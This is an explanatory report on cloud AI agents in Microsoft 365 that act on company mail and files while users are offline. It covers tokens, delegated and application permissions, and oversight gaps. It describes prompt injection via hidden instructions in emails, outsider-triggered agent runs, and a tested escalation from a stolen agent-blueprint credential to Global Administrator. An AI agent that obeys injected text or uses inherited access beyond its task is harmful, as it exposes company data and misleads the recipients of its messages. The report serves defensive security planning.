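# Cloud AI agents working on company data while users are offline: permissions, audit trails and security risks

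## What cloud agents do with company data after the user logs off

A cloud AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step work. It runs on a provider's servers instead of the user's own machine, so the work continues after the user logs off. Companies use these agents to sort mail, write and edit documents, book meetings and send messages. To read company data while the employee is offline, an agent needs either the employee's access or its own.

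The best-documented case is Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook for mail, Teams for chat and meetings, OneDrive for a person's own files and SharePoint for shared ones. During 2026 Microsoft added several agents to it under the Copilot name, each needing less prompting than the one before.

### Agents, tenants and permissions

After a chatbot answers, the user has to act on the answer, for example by pasting a draft into an email, picking the recipients and sending it. An agent takes those steps as well. It works in a loop. The software passes the user's instruction to the model, which proposes a step, such as searching a mailbox. The software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for its agent Copilot Cowork, Cowork shows the user a preview and waits for consent before a sensitive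 step, such as sending an email.

Cowork also runs longer than Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* gives seconds to minutes for a chat request and minutes to hours for a Cowork task. On its adoption site, Microsoft describes chat as a conversation in which the user steers each step, and Cowork as an assignment in which the user sets a goal and checks in at milestones. Few people will watch an hours-long task from start to finish, even during working hours.

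Some agents run on the user's laptop instead. When Microsoft announced Cowork in March 2026, Anthropic's similar product, Claude Cowork, ran on the user's own device, Fortune (2026) reported. Jared Spataro, who leads Microsoft's AI at Work efforts, told the magazine it was "a feature, not a bug" that Microsoft's product did not work locally. He argued that a local agent lacks access to a company's cloud data and raises security concerns at scale. However, Spataro was promoting Microsoft's product, and putting a laptop to sleep stops a local agent but not one running in a data centre.

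The two designs overlap in Cowork. It cannot open files on the user's device and works with OneDrive and SharePoint instead. It can also operate websites through the Edge browser on the user's computer, but the computer has to stay awake for those tasks, according to *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's running release log for the product (ilyagrebnov, 2026). A job that depends on the local browser therefore cannot run overnight on a closed laptop.

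Each organisation that subscribes to such a service has a tenant, its own area of the service with its users, data and settings. The tenant's administrators decide who can use which agents.

Within the tenant, a program shows what it may do with an access token, a short-lived digital pass. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. A delegated permission lets the program act for a particular user, and only within what that user may do. If a finance manager cannot open the payroll folder, a program acting for that manager cannot open it either. An application permission belongs to the program itself, with no user involved, so it is not limited by any employee's access.

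Cowork acts for the user and inherits the user's permissions, and Microsoft states that the user's account authorises every action. The agent therefore cannot open files that the employee has no access to. However, these permissions do not limit it to the files a given task needs, and employees can usually open far more than that.

### Microsoft's agents from March to November 2026

Microsoft built Cowork with the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. It first announced the agent in *Copilot Cowork*, as a research preview for a limited set of customers. The announcement described a sandboxed cloud environment (one sealed off from other systems) where a plan "continues in the background" while the user does something else. On 30 March 2026, Cowork reached Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. In *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, Microsoft told administrators that the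 agent was on by default for eligible tenants and that they didn't need to take any action.

General release followed on 16 June, with the opposite default. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) says Cowork stays off until an administrator enables it and chooses who gets access. It also advertises that tasks keep running "even when your laptop is off". Microsoft counted more than half of the Fortune 500 as users in June and nearly 80% by November. These company counts give little idea of how many employees use the agent, though Microsoft reports more than 5,000 monthly users at the drug maker Lilly.

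In its basic form, Cowork starts work when a user types a request, but scheduled prompts let it run tasks without a new request each time. The user describes a task and a time in ordinary language, such as a briefing every morning at nine, and Cowork runs the task at that time. Microsoft states in the *Application card* that Cowork takes no autonomous action "without user direction or approval", but with a scheduled prompt, the user may have given that direction months earlier.

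Microsoft 365 Copilot also has an older version of scheduled prompts, which runs on Power Platform, Microsoft's toolkit for building apps and automated workflows. On 12 November, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it was moving these prompts to Copilot's own scheduling system and would retire the old version on 31 December. The new system works even in tenants that have disabled Power Automate, Power Platform's workflow tool. A company that relied on disabling Power Automate to block scheduled prompts should check whether another setting blocks them in the new system.

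An email from a particular sender, an @mention in a Teams channel, a keyword or a meeting can start an event-driven task. Microsoft's release log describes the feature without a date. Two IT firms, Braintree and Peakup, date it to July 2026, and Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) listed it by 8 September. In one of ilyagrebnov's examples, a customer writes about renewing a contract, and Cowork summarises the thread, pulls the deal terms and account history, models the options in Excel and drafts a reply in the user's voice. These tasks run with the user's permissions and by default produce drafts for approval, though the user can give each trigger more autonomy.

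Braintree is right that the novelty is "the trigger, not a new set of privileges", but some triggers give outsiders influence over the agent. The employee controls a schedule, but anyone who can send the right email can set off an email trigger. An outsider can then choose when the agent runs and write some of the text it reads.

Microsoft (2026) introduced a different design on 2 June when it announced Scout, the first of its "Autopilots", which are always-on agents with their own identity. Scout has an account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and programs, so its work appears there under its own name. Without being asked each time, it can arrange meetings across time zones, block out calendar time before a deadline and flag stalled decisions. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* contrasts this with earlier workplace assistants,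 which answered a prompt and then stopped.

Scout was an experimental release and only partly a cloud agent. Microsoft says it works across cloud, desktop and web, but customers in the Frontier programme had to install it. They also needed a device-management policy, a signed opt-in and a GitHub Copilot licence.

By the autumn, Autopilot had become a product name. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported on 29 September that a private preview was due at the end of that month. On 17 November, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced that the rollout to Frontier customers was starting that day. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), an independent tally of the features Microsoft presented at the conference, lists 76 of 215 as generally available and Autopilot among those that need early access.

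Autopilot needs the least prompting of these products. In its conference announcement, Microsoft (2026) describes an agent that monitors Teams channels, follows up on unanswered emails, handles recurring tasks and runs whole projects, all "without waiting for a prompt". One example is a supplier review, in which Autopilot builds the schedule, prepares the meetings and contacts people for updates on its own. Each Autopilot has a named human manager and its own agent identity, which is an account in the company directory that belongs to the agent rather than to a person.

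According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), Autopilot maps the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan, and starts once the user approves it. It then pursues standing goals, such as keeping a procurement process on track, and continues working in the cloud after the user turns off the laptop. It can also fill in web forms on what Microsoft calls a Remote Computer, without relying on the user's own browser. In Microsoft's demonstration, Autopilot enters an expense report this way and checks with the user before submitting it. Administrators choose whether agent sessions run only in the cloud or also on managed devices, and whether the agent's actions are approved automatically.

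Besides Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the trade site Business Tech Navigator (2026) lists Salesforce's Agentforce 3 and Google's Gemini Enterprise as competitors to Microsoft's agent. A company may well use more than one of these services. Claude Cowork has a connector to Microsoft 365, and Microsoft is extending Agent 365, its console for managing agents, to platforms from Anthropic, OpenAI and Salesforce.

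### What changes when the user is away

A user who has closed their laptop may still be available. Cowork has a phone app, so someone on a train can read a preview and approve it. The harder case is an unattended run, in which the agent works while the user isn't there to watch or answer, for instance because they are asleep.

An agent that works while the user is offline needs access that outlasts the user's session. Access tokens expire quickly, and the user is not there to sign in for a new one. The service can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens without another sign-in, or the agent can use its own credentials. Either way, the provider can still get into an employee's mailbox after the employee closes the laptop for the evening, and anyone who manages to steer the agent can use that access overnight.

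Much of Cowork's safety design assumes that someone is watching the screen. The agent displays each step as it works, and the *Application card* advises users to monitor progress on complex tasks and to pause or cancel them if needed. In its guide to Cowork for personal accounts, Microsoft warns that Copilot may make mistakes or "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions", and asks users to monitor results closely. Such instructions are a form of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in an email, file or web page as an instruction. When the user is offline, nobody sees the steps as they happen. Reading them the next morning helps to explain what happened, but by then it is too late to pause or cancel the task. A bad draft can sit in a folder overnight without doing harm, but a bad email sent to another company may be impossible to recall.

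The agent's questions also go unanswered. When Cowork lacks a piece of information, it offers the user a set of choices, and the task shows the status "Needs user input" until the user replies. Only the user can select Skip to let the work continue without an answer. Approval prompts, the requests to confirm an action before the agent takes it, also wait for the user. Microsoft's October post on event-driven tasks, *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, explains that Cowork prepares a message or a change to a record in another system and then waits for approval.

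Waiting for the user's approval before sending messages is the cautious choice, but the employee then arrives to a queue of unsent drafts, which defeats much of the purpose of running the agent at night. Alternatively, the user can give advance approval when setting up the task, so the agent doesn't have to ask on each run. This gets the work done by morning, but the user is approving messages before the agent has written them or received the emails they are about.

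### A nightly invoice run

A hypothetical manufacturer's finance manager receives suppliers' invoices by email. The company keeps its signed supply contracts on one SharePoint site. The manager has set up an agent to run at 02:00 each night. It reads the mail received since the previous run, picks out the invoices, finds each supplier's contract and compares prices, quantities and payment terms. If an invoice doesn't match the contract, the agent emails the supplier to ask for a corrected one.

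One night, a supplier bills the company for 500 valves at €46 each, although the contract price is €42. The agent writes to the supplier that the invoice is €2,000 too high, but it does not pay anyone. Microsoft's *Application card* excludes financial transactions that bypass approval from Cowork's intended uses, and the example stays within that limit.

The task requires reading one mailbox and one SharePoint site and sending mail. The finance manager's own account has access to much more, including salary files, bank correspondence and drafts of the annual accounts. A scheduled prompt in Cowork inherits all of that access. An Autopilot has its own account, and administrators can give it narrower access.

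The agent has to open messages from people outside the company because they send the invoices, so anyone who knows the manager's address can add to what it reads. It also emails suppliers, who have reason to treat its messages as coming from the manager. Cowork's usual approval step would hold the message about the valves as a draft until morning, but the manager wants the queries sent before suppliers start work and has approved such messages in advance. If the agent has read the wrong contract, the mistaken demand will have been in the supplier's inbox for six and a half hours when the manager opens the laptop at 08:30.

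## How the agent keeps access: identities and tokens

The invoice agent needs a valid access token to open email at 02:00, while the finance manager is asleep. A token from the previous afternoon will probably have expired. The sample agent token in Microsoft's reference on token contents lasts eight hours and five minutes, so one issued at 17:00 would expire at 01:05. When the security firm Compass Security tested Microsoft's agent accounts in May 2026, the tokens lasted ten or twenty minutes. The agent has to get a new token during the night, and how it does so determines whose access it uses and whose name the mail service records.

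Microsoft gives agents accounts through Entra Agent ID, part of its Entra directory. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives a program limited access to a service without revealing the user's password to it. An agent can act on behalf of a signed-in user, under its own agent identity, or through its own user account. All three depend on a parent object called the agent identity blueprint.

### The blueprint

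A blueprint is a template that a company uses to create agents. The manufacturer could create separate invoice agents for France, Germany and Spain from one blueprint. Each would have its own agent identity in the directory, but no password or key. According to Microsoft, the blueprint has to get tokens for them.

The blueprint can prove its identity with one of several credentials. A client secret is a long password for a program, and a certificate does the same job with a cryptographic key. A managed identity is a credential that Microsoft's cloud issues and replaces automatically. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* recommends managed identities and warns against using client secrets in live systems. Someone has to store a client secret, and anyone who copies it can use it.

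To start work, the agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent it will act as. Entra returns an exchange token, which the software uses in its next request to prove to Entra that the agent belongs to the blueprint. The token has no other use, so it can't open a mailbox.

### Acting on behalf of the user

In the on-behalf-of flow, a service swaps a user's token for another that lets it act for that user elsewhere. With an Entra agent, the swap has five steps:

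1. The finance manager signs in to an app, such as a chat window. The app receives a user token intended for the blueprint.
2. The app passes this token to the agent's software.
3. The software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and receives an exchange token.
4. The agent presents the exchange token and the manager's token together.
5. Entra checks both and returns an access token for the service that the agent wants to use. For mail and files, that service is usually Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data.

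The agent needs both tokens, because the manager's token shows that a user signed in and the exchange token shows which agent is making the request. Entra also rejects a user token meant for a different service, so the agent can't swap the manager's Graph token for one of its own.

The resulting access token lists the manager as the person whose access applies and the agent as the program making the request. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas tested all three arrangements for the security company Semperis and decoded the tokens. Their on-behalf-of token contained the user's name and ID, the agent's ID, and delegated permissions.

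Someone has to consent to those permissions beforehand, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who. Microsoft's *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents* tells developers to send each user a consent link for the agent identity. According to *Agent OAuth flows*, that link produces an error, and an administrator has to consent on the blueprint instead, after which the agents inherit the permissions. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow*, from Entradiff, a site that tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft added this warning in August 2026, so it is probably the current rule. If so, an administrator decides once what all agents under the blueprint may do on behalf of employees, and the finance manager may never see a consent screen.

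After the manager closes the laptop, the agent can use its current access token until the token expires. It can then get another only if the app or the agent has kept a refresh token.

### Acting under the agent's own identity

An agent that uses its own identity doesn't need a user to sign in. The software gets an exchange token with the blueprint's credential, and the agent presents it to Entra. As Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes, Entra checks the exchange token and issues the agent its own access token, which contains no user identity.

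This access token carries application permissions, which an administrator has to grant. Microsoft suggests having the agent send the administrator a consent link in a chat message. That is convenient, but administrators who get used to approving such links will find it harder to recognise a malicious one.

The arrangement works the same at 02:00 as at 14:00, and it would keep working if the manager left the company. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* recommends it for scheduled tasks and for background work without a user. However, the agent's access then depends entirely on the permissions the administrator has granted.

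### Acting through the agent's own user account

Some parts of Microsoft 365, such as mailboxes, are normally tied to a user account and not to a program. Entra can therefore give an agent its own user account. With the right licences, the account has a mailbox and OneDrive storage, and it appears in the organisational chart. Colleagues can @mention it in Teams.

The account has no password, and Microsoft exempts it from multi-factor authentication because it has no phone or security key to confirm a sign-in. Only its parent agent identity can use it. Each agent identity can have at most one such account, and deleting the agent identity also deletes the account.

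The agent needs three requests to get an access token for a user account. It first uses the blueprint's credential to get the usual exchange token. It then presents that token to get a second exchange token for the agent identity. Finally, it presents both tokens with the ID of the user account, and Entra returns the access token. An administrator has to authorise the agent identity to act for the account beforehand, but no person signs in, so the agent can run overnight.

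The permissions in this token are delegated, but the "user" whose access limits them is the agent's own account. The agent can't open the payroll folder unless someone has shared it with that account. The same limit applies to the finance manager's mailbox, so the manufacturer would have to share that mailbox with the agent's account or ask suppliers to send invoices to the agent's address. If the agent sent queries from its own mailbox, the supplier would receive the one about the valves under the agent's name rather than the manager's.

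### What the tokens contain

An access token consists of named fields called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, meaning the person or program whose access applies. The `azp` claim, short for "authorised party", identifies the program that requested the token; in older tokens this claim is named `appid`. The `scp` claim lists delegated permissions, and the `roles` claim lists application permissions.

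With plain words in place of the long identification numbers and permission names, two of the possible tokens for the invoice run look like this:

| Claim | Token on behalf of the manager | Token for the agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Finance manager | Invoice agent |
| `azp` | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| `scp` | Read mail, send mail, read files | (empty) |
| `roles` | (none) | Read mail, send mail, read files |

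When the agent uses a token to act on behalf of the manager, the mail service applies the manager's access and can still record that an agent made the request. A token for the agent's own identity doesn't identify any person, so if the €2,000 demand turns out to be wrong, someone has to look up who is responsible for the agent.

A token for the agent's user account is like the token for acting on behalf of the manager, except that the subject is the agent's account. Microsoft marks the subject as a "user" in both, so a service that checks only this marking will treat the agent's account as an employee. To tell the two tokens apart, the service has to read two claims that Microsoft adds, `xms_sub_fct` and `xms_act_fct`, which contain codes for the type of subject and the type of requester. Code 11 stands for an agent identity and code 13 for an agent's user account.

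Another claim identifies the blueprint. Microsoft advises services to log this claim but not to grant access based on it, because doing so would give access to every agent under the blueprint.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates a user when the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's own. For example, if an agent impersonating a finance manager emails a supplier in the middle of the night and the supplier complains, the records show only that the manager sent the email at that hour. Under delegation, the service receives both the user's identity and the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, argues that companies should replace impersonation with delegation because agents often act "indistinguishably from users".

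Microsoft's on-behalf-of tokens count as delegation by South's definition, since they identify the user and the agent separately. Cowork can use these tokens, but when it operates the Edge browser on the user's computer, it uses websites where the user has already signed in, according to Microsoft. The website receives the user's existing session and no token that identifies the agent. South considers it nearly impossible for a website to tell such an agent from its user.

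The OAuth standard for token exchange has a claim for delegation called `act`, for "actor". Microsoft's list of agent claims has `azp` instead. The difference hardly matters when one agent works for one user, but it does if the invoice agent asks a second agent to find the supplier's contract. The `azp` claim can identify only one program, whereas the standard allows one `act` claim to contain another, so a single token could identify the contract agent, the invoice agent and the manager. Under the standard, services are not supposed to base access decisions on the earlier actors, so the nested claim is mostly useful for working out afterwards who asked whom.

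### Where the 02:00 run gets its token

The on-behalf-of flow starts from a user's token, and at 02:00 the finance manager can't supply one. The usual solution is a refresh token, which Microsoft supports in this flow for "asynchronous scenarios and background processes" (*Agent OAuth flows*). The agent gets and stores the refresh token while the manager is signed in. During the night, the agent sends the refresh token to Entra and receives a new access token that still identifies the manager.

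The agent must also send a new exchange token with this request, and it can only get one with the blueprint's credential. A thief who copies only the refresh token therefore can't use it. The protection is weaker against someone who breaks into the agent's servers, because the software there must be able to use both the refresh token and the credential.

When the agent renews its access with a refresh token, Entra counts this as a "non-interactive" sign-in on the user's behalf, according to Microsoft's guide to sign-in records. The records can therefore show the finance manager signing in at 02:00 while asleep. An investigator who doesn't know about the agent could easily mistake that for a break-in.

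A stored grant is a record in the directory that someone has consented to certain permissions, so Entra can issue tokens without asking for consent again. But a grant doesn't show that the manager has signed in, so the agent can't act as the manager with a grant alone. A grant is enough for the agent's own user account because the agent can supply everything else itself.

The developer can also have the agent switch identities, so that it acts for the manager during the day and under its own identity at night. South describes such hybrid agents. The switch can change which files the agent can open. An agent that finds every contract during an afternoon test on the manager's behalf might lack access to one supplier's contract at night, or have access to far more than the manager does. A company that plans to use such an agent should test it under the identity it will use at night.

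According to IBM, its agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, stores an access token and a refresh token for each user who authorises a connection. Each time the agent uses a tool, the platform checks whether the access token is still valid. If it has expired, the platform uses the refresh token to get a new one and tries the tool again, without the user having to do anything.

For the invoice run, a refresh token is the simplest choice if the queries have to come from the finance manager's address. The agent's own user account looks better for a job that will run every night for years. It doesn't depend on one employee staying in their role, and the company can limit its access to the mailbox and contracts it needs.

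### What Microsoft has published about Cowork

Cowork works with the user's access, but Microsoft has not published which credential a scheduled run uses. According to *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations*, a Microsoft training page from the preview period, Cowork uses the user's Entra sign-in. A Microsoft FAQ from the same period refers to the user's "existing Microsoft 365 credentials". Neither these pages nor Microsoft's guide for Cowork administrators explains how Cowork gets a token when the user has been offline for nine hours.

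Microsoft states in its list of network requirements that Cowork uses a single Microsoft application as the "token audience" for all service requests. The audience is the service for which a token is intended. This is consistent with an on-behalf-of exchange, where a central service receives the user's token and swaps it for others, but it doesn't prove that Cowork works that way.

Connectors link Cowork to services outside Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork* says that each user has to sign in to a connector personally the first time. Cowork then "remembers the user's authorization" until the user or an administrator revokes it. This means Microsoft has to store something that outlasts the session, probably a refresh token. The same mechanism probably supports scheduled runs on mail and files, but this is an inference.

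Microsoft is more explicit about declarative agents, a simpler type of Copilot agent that companies set up with instructions and plugins. A central service stores their OAuth tokens. Users have no built-in way to clear them, and Microsoft warns that tokens may persist after someone uninstalls the agent. An employee who uninstalls such an agent could reasonably assume that doing so also ends its access.

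A company that plans to run Cowork overnight should ask Microsoft which credential the agent uses, because that affects what administrators have to revoke to stop a run.

### Does OAuth suit agents that work alone?

South argues that OAuth works well when a user is present and the agent stays within one organisation's systems. The paper's example of a bad fit is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee, ordering equipment and creating accounts. South calls short-lived tokens tied to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with such work and wants the agent to have a lasting identity separate from the user's.

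That claim is too strong if it applies to OAuth as a whole. Refresh tokens are meant to let a program continue after the user leaves, and South's own paper recommends refreshing tokens securely for long tasks. The objection holds better for consent, because the finance manager approves the agent's messages before the related invoices arrive. A refresh token extends the original permission without anyone making a new judgement about how the agent uses it.

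South proposes solving this with a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent sends an approval request to the user's phone and continues with other work until the user replies. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object that this can't keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents make. The invoice agent might send only three queries a night, so volume wouldn't be a problem, but it would still have to wake the manager or wait for a reply.

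The other main criticism concerns chains of agents. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles delegation from a user to one agent well but doesn't provide a complete way to trace permission from the user through a second and third agent. Without one, the second agent may receive more access than its part of the job requires, and the service at the end of the chain may receive no indication that a user was involved.

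Token exchange partly fixes this. Before asking the contract agent for help, the invoice agent can swap its token for a narrower one that only permits reading one SharePoint site. The contract agent then can't send mail, even if someone tricks it into trying. Each exchange goes through a central server. This adds some delay, but it lets the server apply the company's rules each time, and South notes that it also makes revocation simpler.

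South also describes two token formats, Biscuits and Macaroons, that let an agent narrow a token's permissions without contacting a server. This avoids the delay, but nobody has a reliable way to cancel the narrowed copies once agents have passed them on.

Within the manufacturer's own tenant, token exchange should work well enough, because every agent and service trusts the same directory. It becomes harder if the contract agent belongs to a supplier, whose systems don't trust the manufacturer's tokens by default. South points to draft standards for passing identity between organisations, but companies can't yet assume a supplier supports them.

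A more basic problem is that many companies don't treat agents as separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations do, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed code that gives a program access to a service. If several agents share one, the service can't tell them apart or identify the user behind each request.

### When the user's token gets lost

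An agent can also lose the user's identity because of how a platform connects its parts. Coronado (2026) reported such a case on Microsoft's support forum on 26 March, in *OAuth Identity Passthrough Not Supported for Foundry Agents Published to M365 Copilot*. Coronado had built an agent in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developing agents. The agent used a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to data and software. The tool's server checked each user's role before answering.

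In Foundry's test area, the server received each user's token and the checks worked. After Coronado published the agent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the server received only a managed identity that belonged to the whole project, so it couldn't identify the user. Users saw a generic error message. A Microsoft moderator confirmed on 30 March that the connection to Copilot did not forward user tokens. The limit also applied to Teams and other channels on the same protocol, and the moderator gave no date for a fix.

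Microsoft may have changed this since. Its documentation for Work IQ, a tool that supplies Foundry agents with Microsoft 365 data, describes an on-behalf-of connection in the signed-in user's context. That connection differs from Coronado's, so the documentation doesn't settle whether the published agent would now work.

Coronado's server rejected the shared identity, so the failure was visible and harmless. A less strict server might have accepted it and given every employee the same access. The agent's answers would have looked normal, and the tests in Foundry would not have detected the problem.

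The moderator suggested that developers could pass the user's email address or ID to the server as ordinary data, but said this is weaker than a token. Entra signs a token, so the server can check that it is genuine. If the model fills in the email address, a prompt injection could make it enter the finance director's instead.

### One credential, many agents

A June 2026 Compass Security analysis of Entra Agent ID focused on the blueprint, which holds all the credentials. Anyone who steals one of these credentials can potentially act as every agent under the blueprint. Controlling the blueprint is equally valuable to an attacker, because a blueprint's owner can add a new credential to it.

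The firm demonstrated this in a test tenant. It started with control of a blueprint owner's account, added a secret to the blueprint and signed in as one of the blueprint's agents. The agent had permission to assign roles in the directory, so the testers used it to make the owner's account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. According to the timestamps, they did this less than eight minutes after adding the secret.

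The attack depended on that unusually powerful permission. The invoice agent wouldn't have it, so an attacker who took over that agent would get mail and contracts but not the whole tenant. Microsoft prevents agents from holding the Global Administrator role, but it had not blocked the permission to assign that role to someone else. Compass Security tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions, and Entra accepted 944 of them.

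The on-behalf-of flow offers some protection if the blueprint's credential is stolen. A thief with only that credential can get an exchange token, but still lacks the finance manager's token. If the agent uses its own identity or user account, the thief needs only the blueprint's credential. Compass Security recommends delegated permissions over application permissions where possible. For an overnight run, delegated permissions usually require storing refresh tokens, which the company must then protect as well.

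The risk also applies to agents that a company buys. A software supplier can keep the blueprint and its credentials in its own tenant, while the agents work in the customer's. Compass Security showed that, after the customer had consented, anyone with the supplier's credential could sign in to the customer's tenant, create a new agent there and have it inherit the approved permissions. Microsoft says that permission inheritance stays within tenant boundaries, but this doesn't contain a credential theft, because the thief creates the new agent inside the customer's tenant.

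The analysis took about two weeks and didn't cover Conditional Access, Microsoft's system for restricting sign-ins by factors such as location or device. Some companies may therefore have defences that the tests left out. Even so, the manufacturer would be wise to keep its invoice agents under a different blueprint from an agent that manages user accounts.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers took data from many companies at once using OAuth tokens obtained from a supplier, Salesloft. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. The tokens were for connections that customers had set up between Drift and Salesforce, where many companies store their sales and support records.

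Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August.

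The attackers didn't need to trick the customers' employees or guess a password, because the customers had already approved the connections. Salesforce received valid tokens from an application it recognised. Multi-factor authentication didn't help because it applies when a person signs in, and the tokens gave access without a sign-in. On 20 August, twelve days after the first known thefts, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens.

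## What the agent is allowed to reach and do

The invoice agent can start work at 02:00 if it has a valid token. What it can open, change or send depends on whose access it uses and which permissions it has.

### Effective access

Effective access is what a program can do after the service has applied every limit. Microsoft 365 applies a different rule in each of the three arrangements.

When an agent acts on behalf of a user, it can do only what both the user's rights and the scopes in the token allow. Suppose a finance manager may read and delete files on the contracts site, but the token has only the scope for reading files. The agent can read the contracts but can't delete them.

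An agent with application permissions can do whatever an administrator has granted. Most of these permissions cover the whole tenant unless the administrator restricts them, so an agent with the application permission to read mail can read every employee's mailbox. Microsoft advises administrators to use such permissions "sparingly". Its example of an acceptable use is an agent that draws organisation charts, which has to read every staff profile but doesn't need to change any.

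An agent with its own user account starts with very little access. It gains more each time someone shares a file or site with it, and it keeps that access until someone removes it. Microsoft calls this "persistent, accumulative access", whereas it describes on-behalf-of access as lasting only for the request. If a colleague adds the invoice agent to a project team to ask it one question, the agent can probably still read the team's files a year later.

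Microsoft warns that anyone who can interact with such an agent might get answers drawn from everything it can access, unless guardrails prevent this. A purchasing assistant who can't open the contracts site could ask the invoice agent what a supplier charges, and the agent might answer. If the agent used the assistant's permissions instead, it couldn't open the contract either. Microsoft filters what its own Sales Development Agent sees before the agent replies to a customer, but doesn't enforce this in other companies' agents.

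### What the employee can open

When Copilot or a similar agent acts on behalf of a user, it can see only what that user can see. This limit is looser than it sounds, because most employees can open far more than they ever use. They still have access to old project sites and to folders that a colleague once shared with the whole company. They don't open these files because they don't know about them or have no reason to look. An agent can search all of them in seconds, and a search for a supplier's name may return a confidential legal memo along with the contract.

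According to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, Copilot and agents "process every document the user can access" unless the company sets policies against it. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can use the same tools to search those documents.

In a hypothetical example, the manufacturer has 600 mailboxes and 2 million files. One night, 80 new messages arrive, including 12 invoices from 12 suppliers. Three of the invoices don't match their contracts.

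| | Needed that night | On behalf of the manager | Application permissions, unrestricted | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files it can open | 12 contracts | 60,000 | 2 million | 900, all on the contracts site |
| Mail it can read | 80 new messages | 45,000 messages in the manager's mailbox | All 600 mailboxes | Messages to the agent's own address |
| Mail it can send | 3 queries to 3 suppliers | Anything to anyone, as the manager | Anything to anyone, as any employee | Anything to anyone, as the agent |

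The agent can open 5,000 files for each one it needs when it acts on the manager's behalf. With its own account, it can open 75 for each one it needs, and it cannot open the salary files or the draft financial accounts. None of the arrangements limits whom the agent can write to.

### The Syskit survey

In September 2026, the software company Syskit published a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers responsible for Microsoft 365 governance at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing (giving more people access to a file than need it) before deploying AI tools. The rest had done a partial review or none.

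The article doesn't make clear which group the 43% describes. Its summary refers to organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365, while its main text refers to respondents generally and to their use of AI tools such as Copilot.

Syskit sells software for managing Microsoft 365 permissions, so it gains if companies worry about them. The answers are also self-reported. Still, respondents were describing gaps in their own work, which people don't usually exaggerate. Their confidence is more doubtful, since 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

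The survey also found that many organisations leave files widely accessible, so an agent could come across them. Of the organisations surveyed, 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions, 33% had files shared with "Everyone", and 35% said that former employees' files remained available to current users. In the past two years, 39% had confirmed a security incident involving misconfiguration or excessive access, though not necessarily AI.

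Although 91% of respondents were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. 9% said they let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. That figure looks too low, since Cowork inherits its user's permissions by design. Some respondents may not have counted Copilot, or may not have known how it works.

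### Narrowing what an agent can open

A site-level grant is the most precise tool for an agent that the company builds itself. Microsoft Graph has a permission called `Sites.Selected`, which gives no access on its own. An administrator then grants the agent access to particular SharePoint sites and can make that access read-only. Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, can similarly limit the agent's mail permissions to chosen mailboxes. With both controls, the manufacturer could use application permissions and still confine the agent to one mailbox and the 900 files on the contracts site.

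Cowork can reach everything the user can open, so to limit it the company has to reduce the user's access or exclude some content from AI use. SharePoint administrators can restrict a site to the members of one group, even if someone has shared its files more widely. Finding the sites that need this is harder. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced the general release of permissions and lifecycle features in its SharePoint Admin Agent. Administrators can ask it for a prioritised list of overshared sites, or for sites that are inactive or have no owner. Someone still has to decide who should lose access, and if a site has no owner, nobody may know who should.

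Sensitivity labels are tags, such as "Confidential", on individual files and emails. A company can set a label to encrypt the file as well. Microsoft lets Cowork return encrypted content only if the user has both the VIEW right, to open the file, and the EXTRACT right, to copy content out of it. The manufacturer could let the finance manager read salary files but withhold EXTRACT, which would keep their contents out of Cowork's answers. A label without encryption would not keep them out by itself.

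Labels also carry over to new documents. If Cowork writes a document or email from several labelled sources, the result gets the highest-priority label among them, including its encryption. In the invoice run, if the valve contract has a label that lets only employees open it, the supplier might not be able to read the query based on it. The user can change an inherited label, but not while offline.

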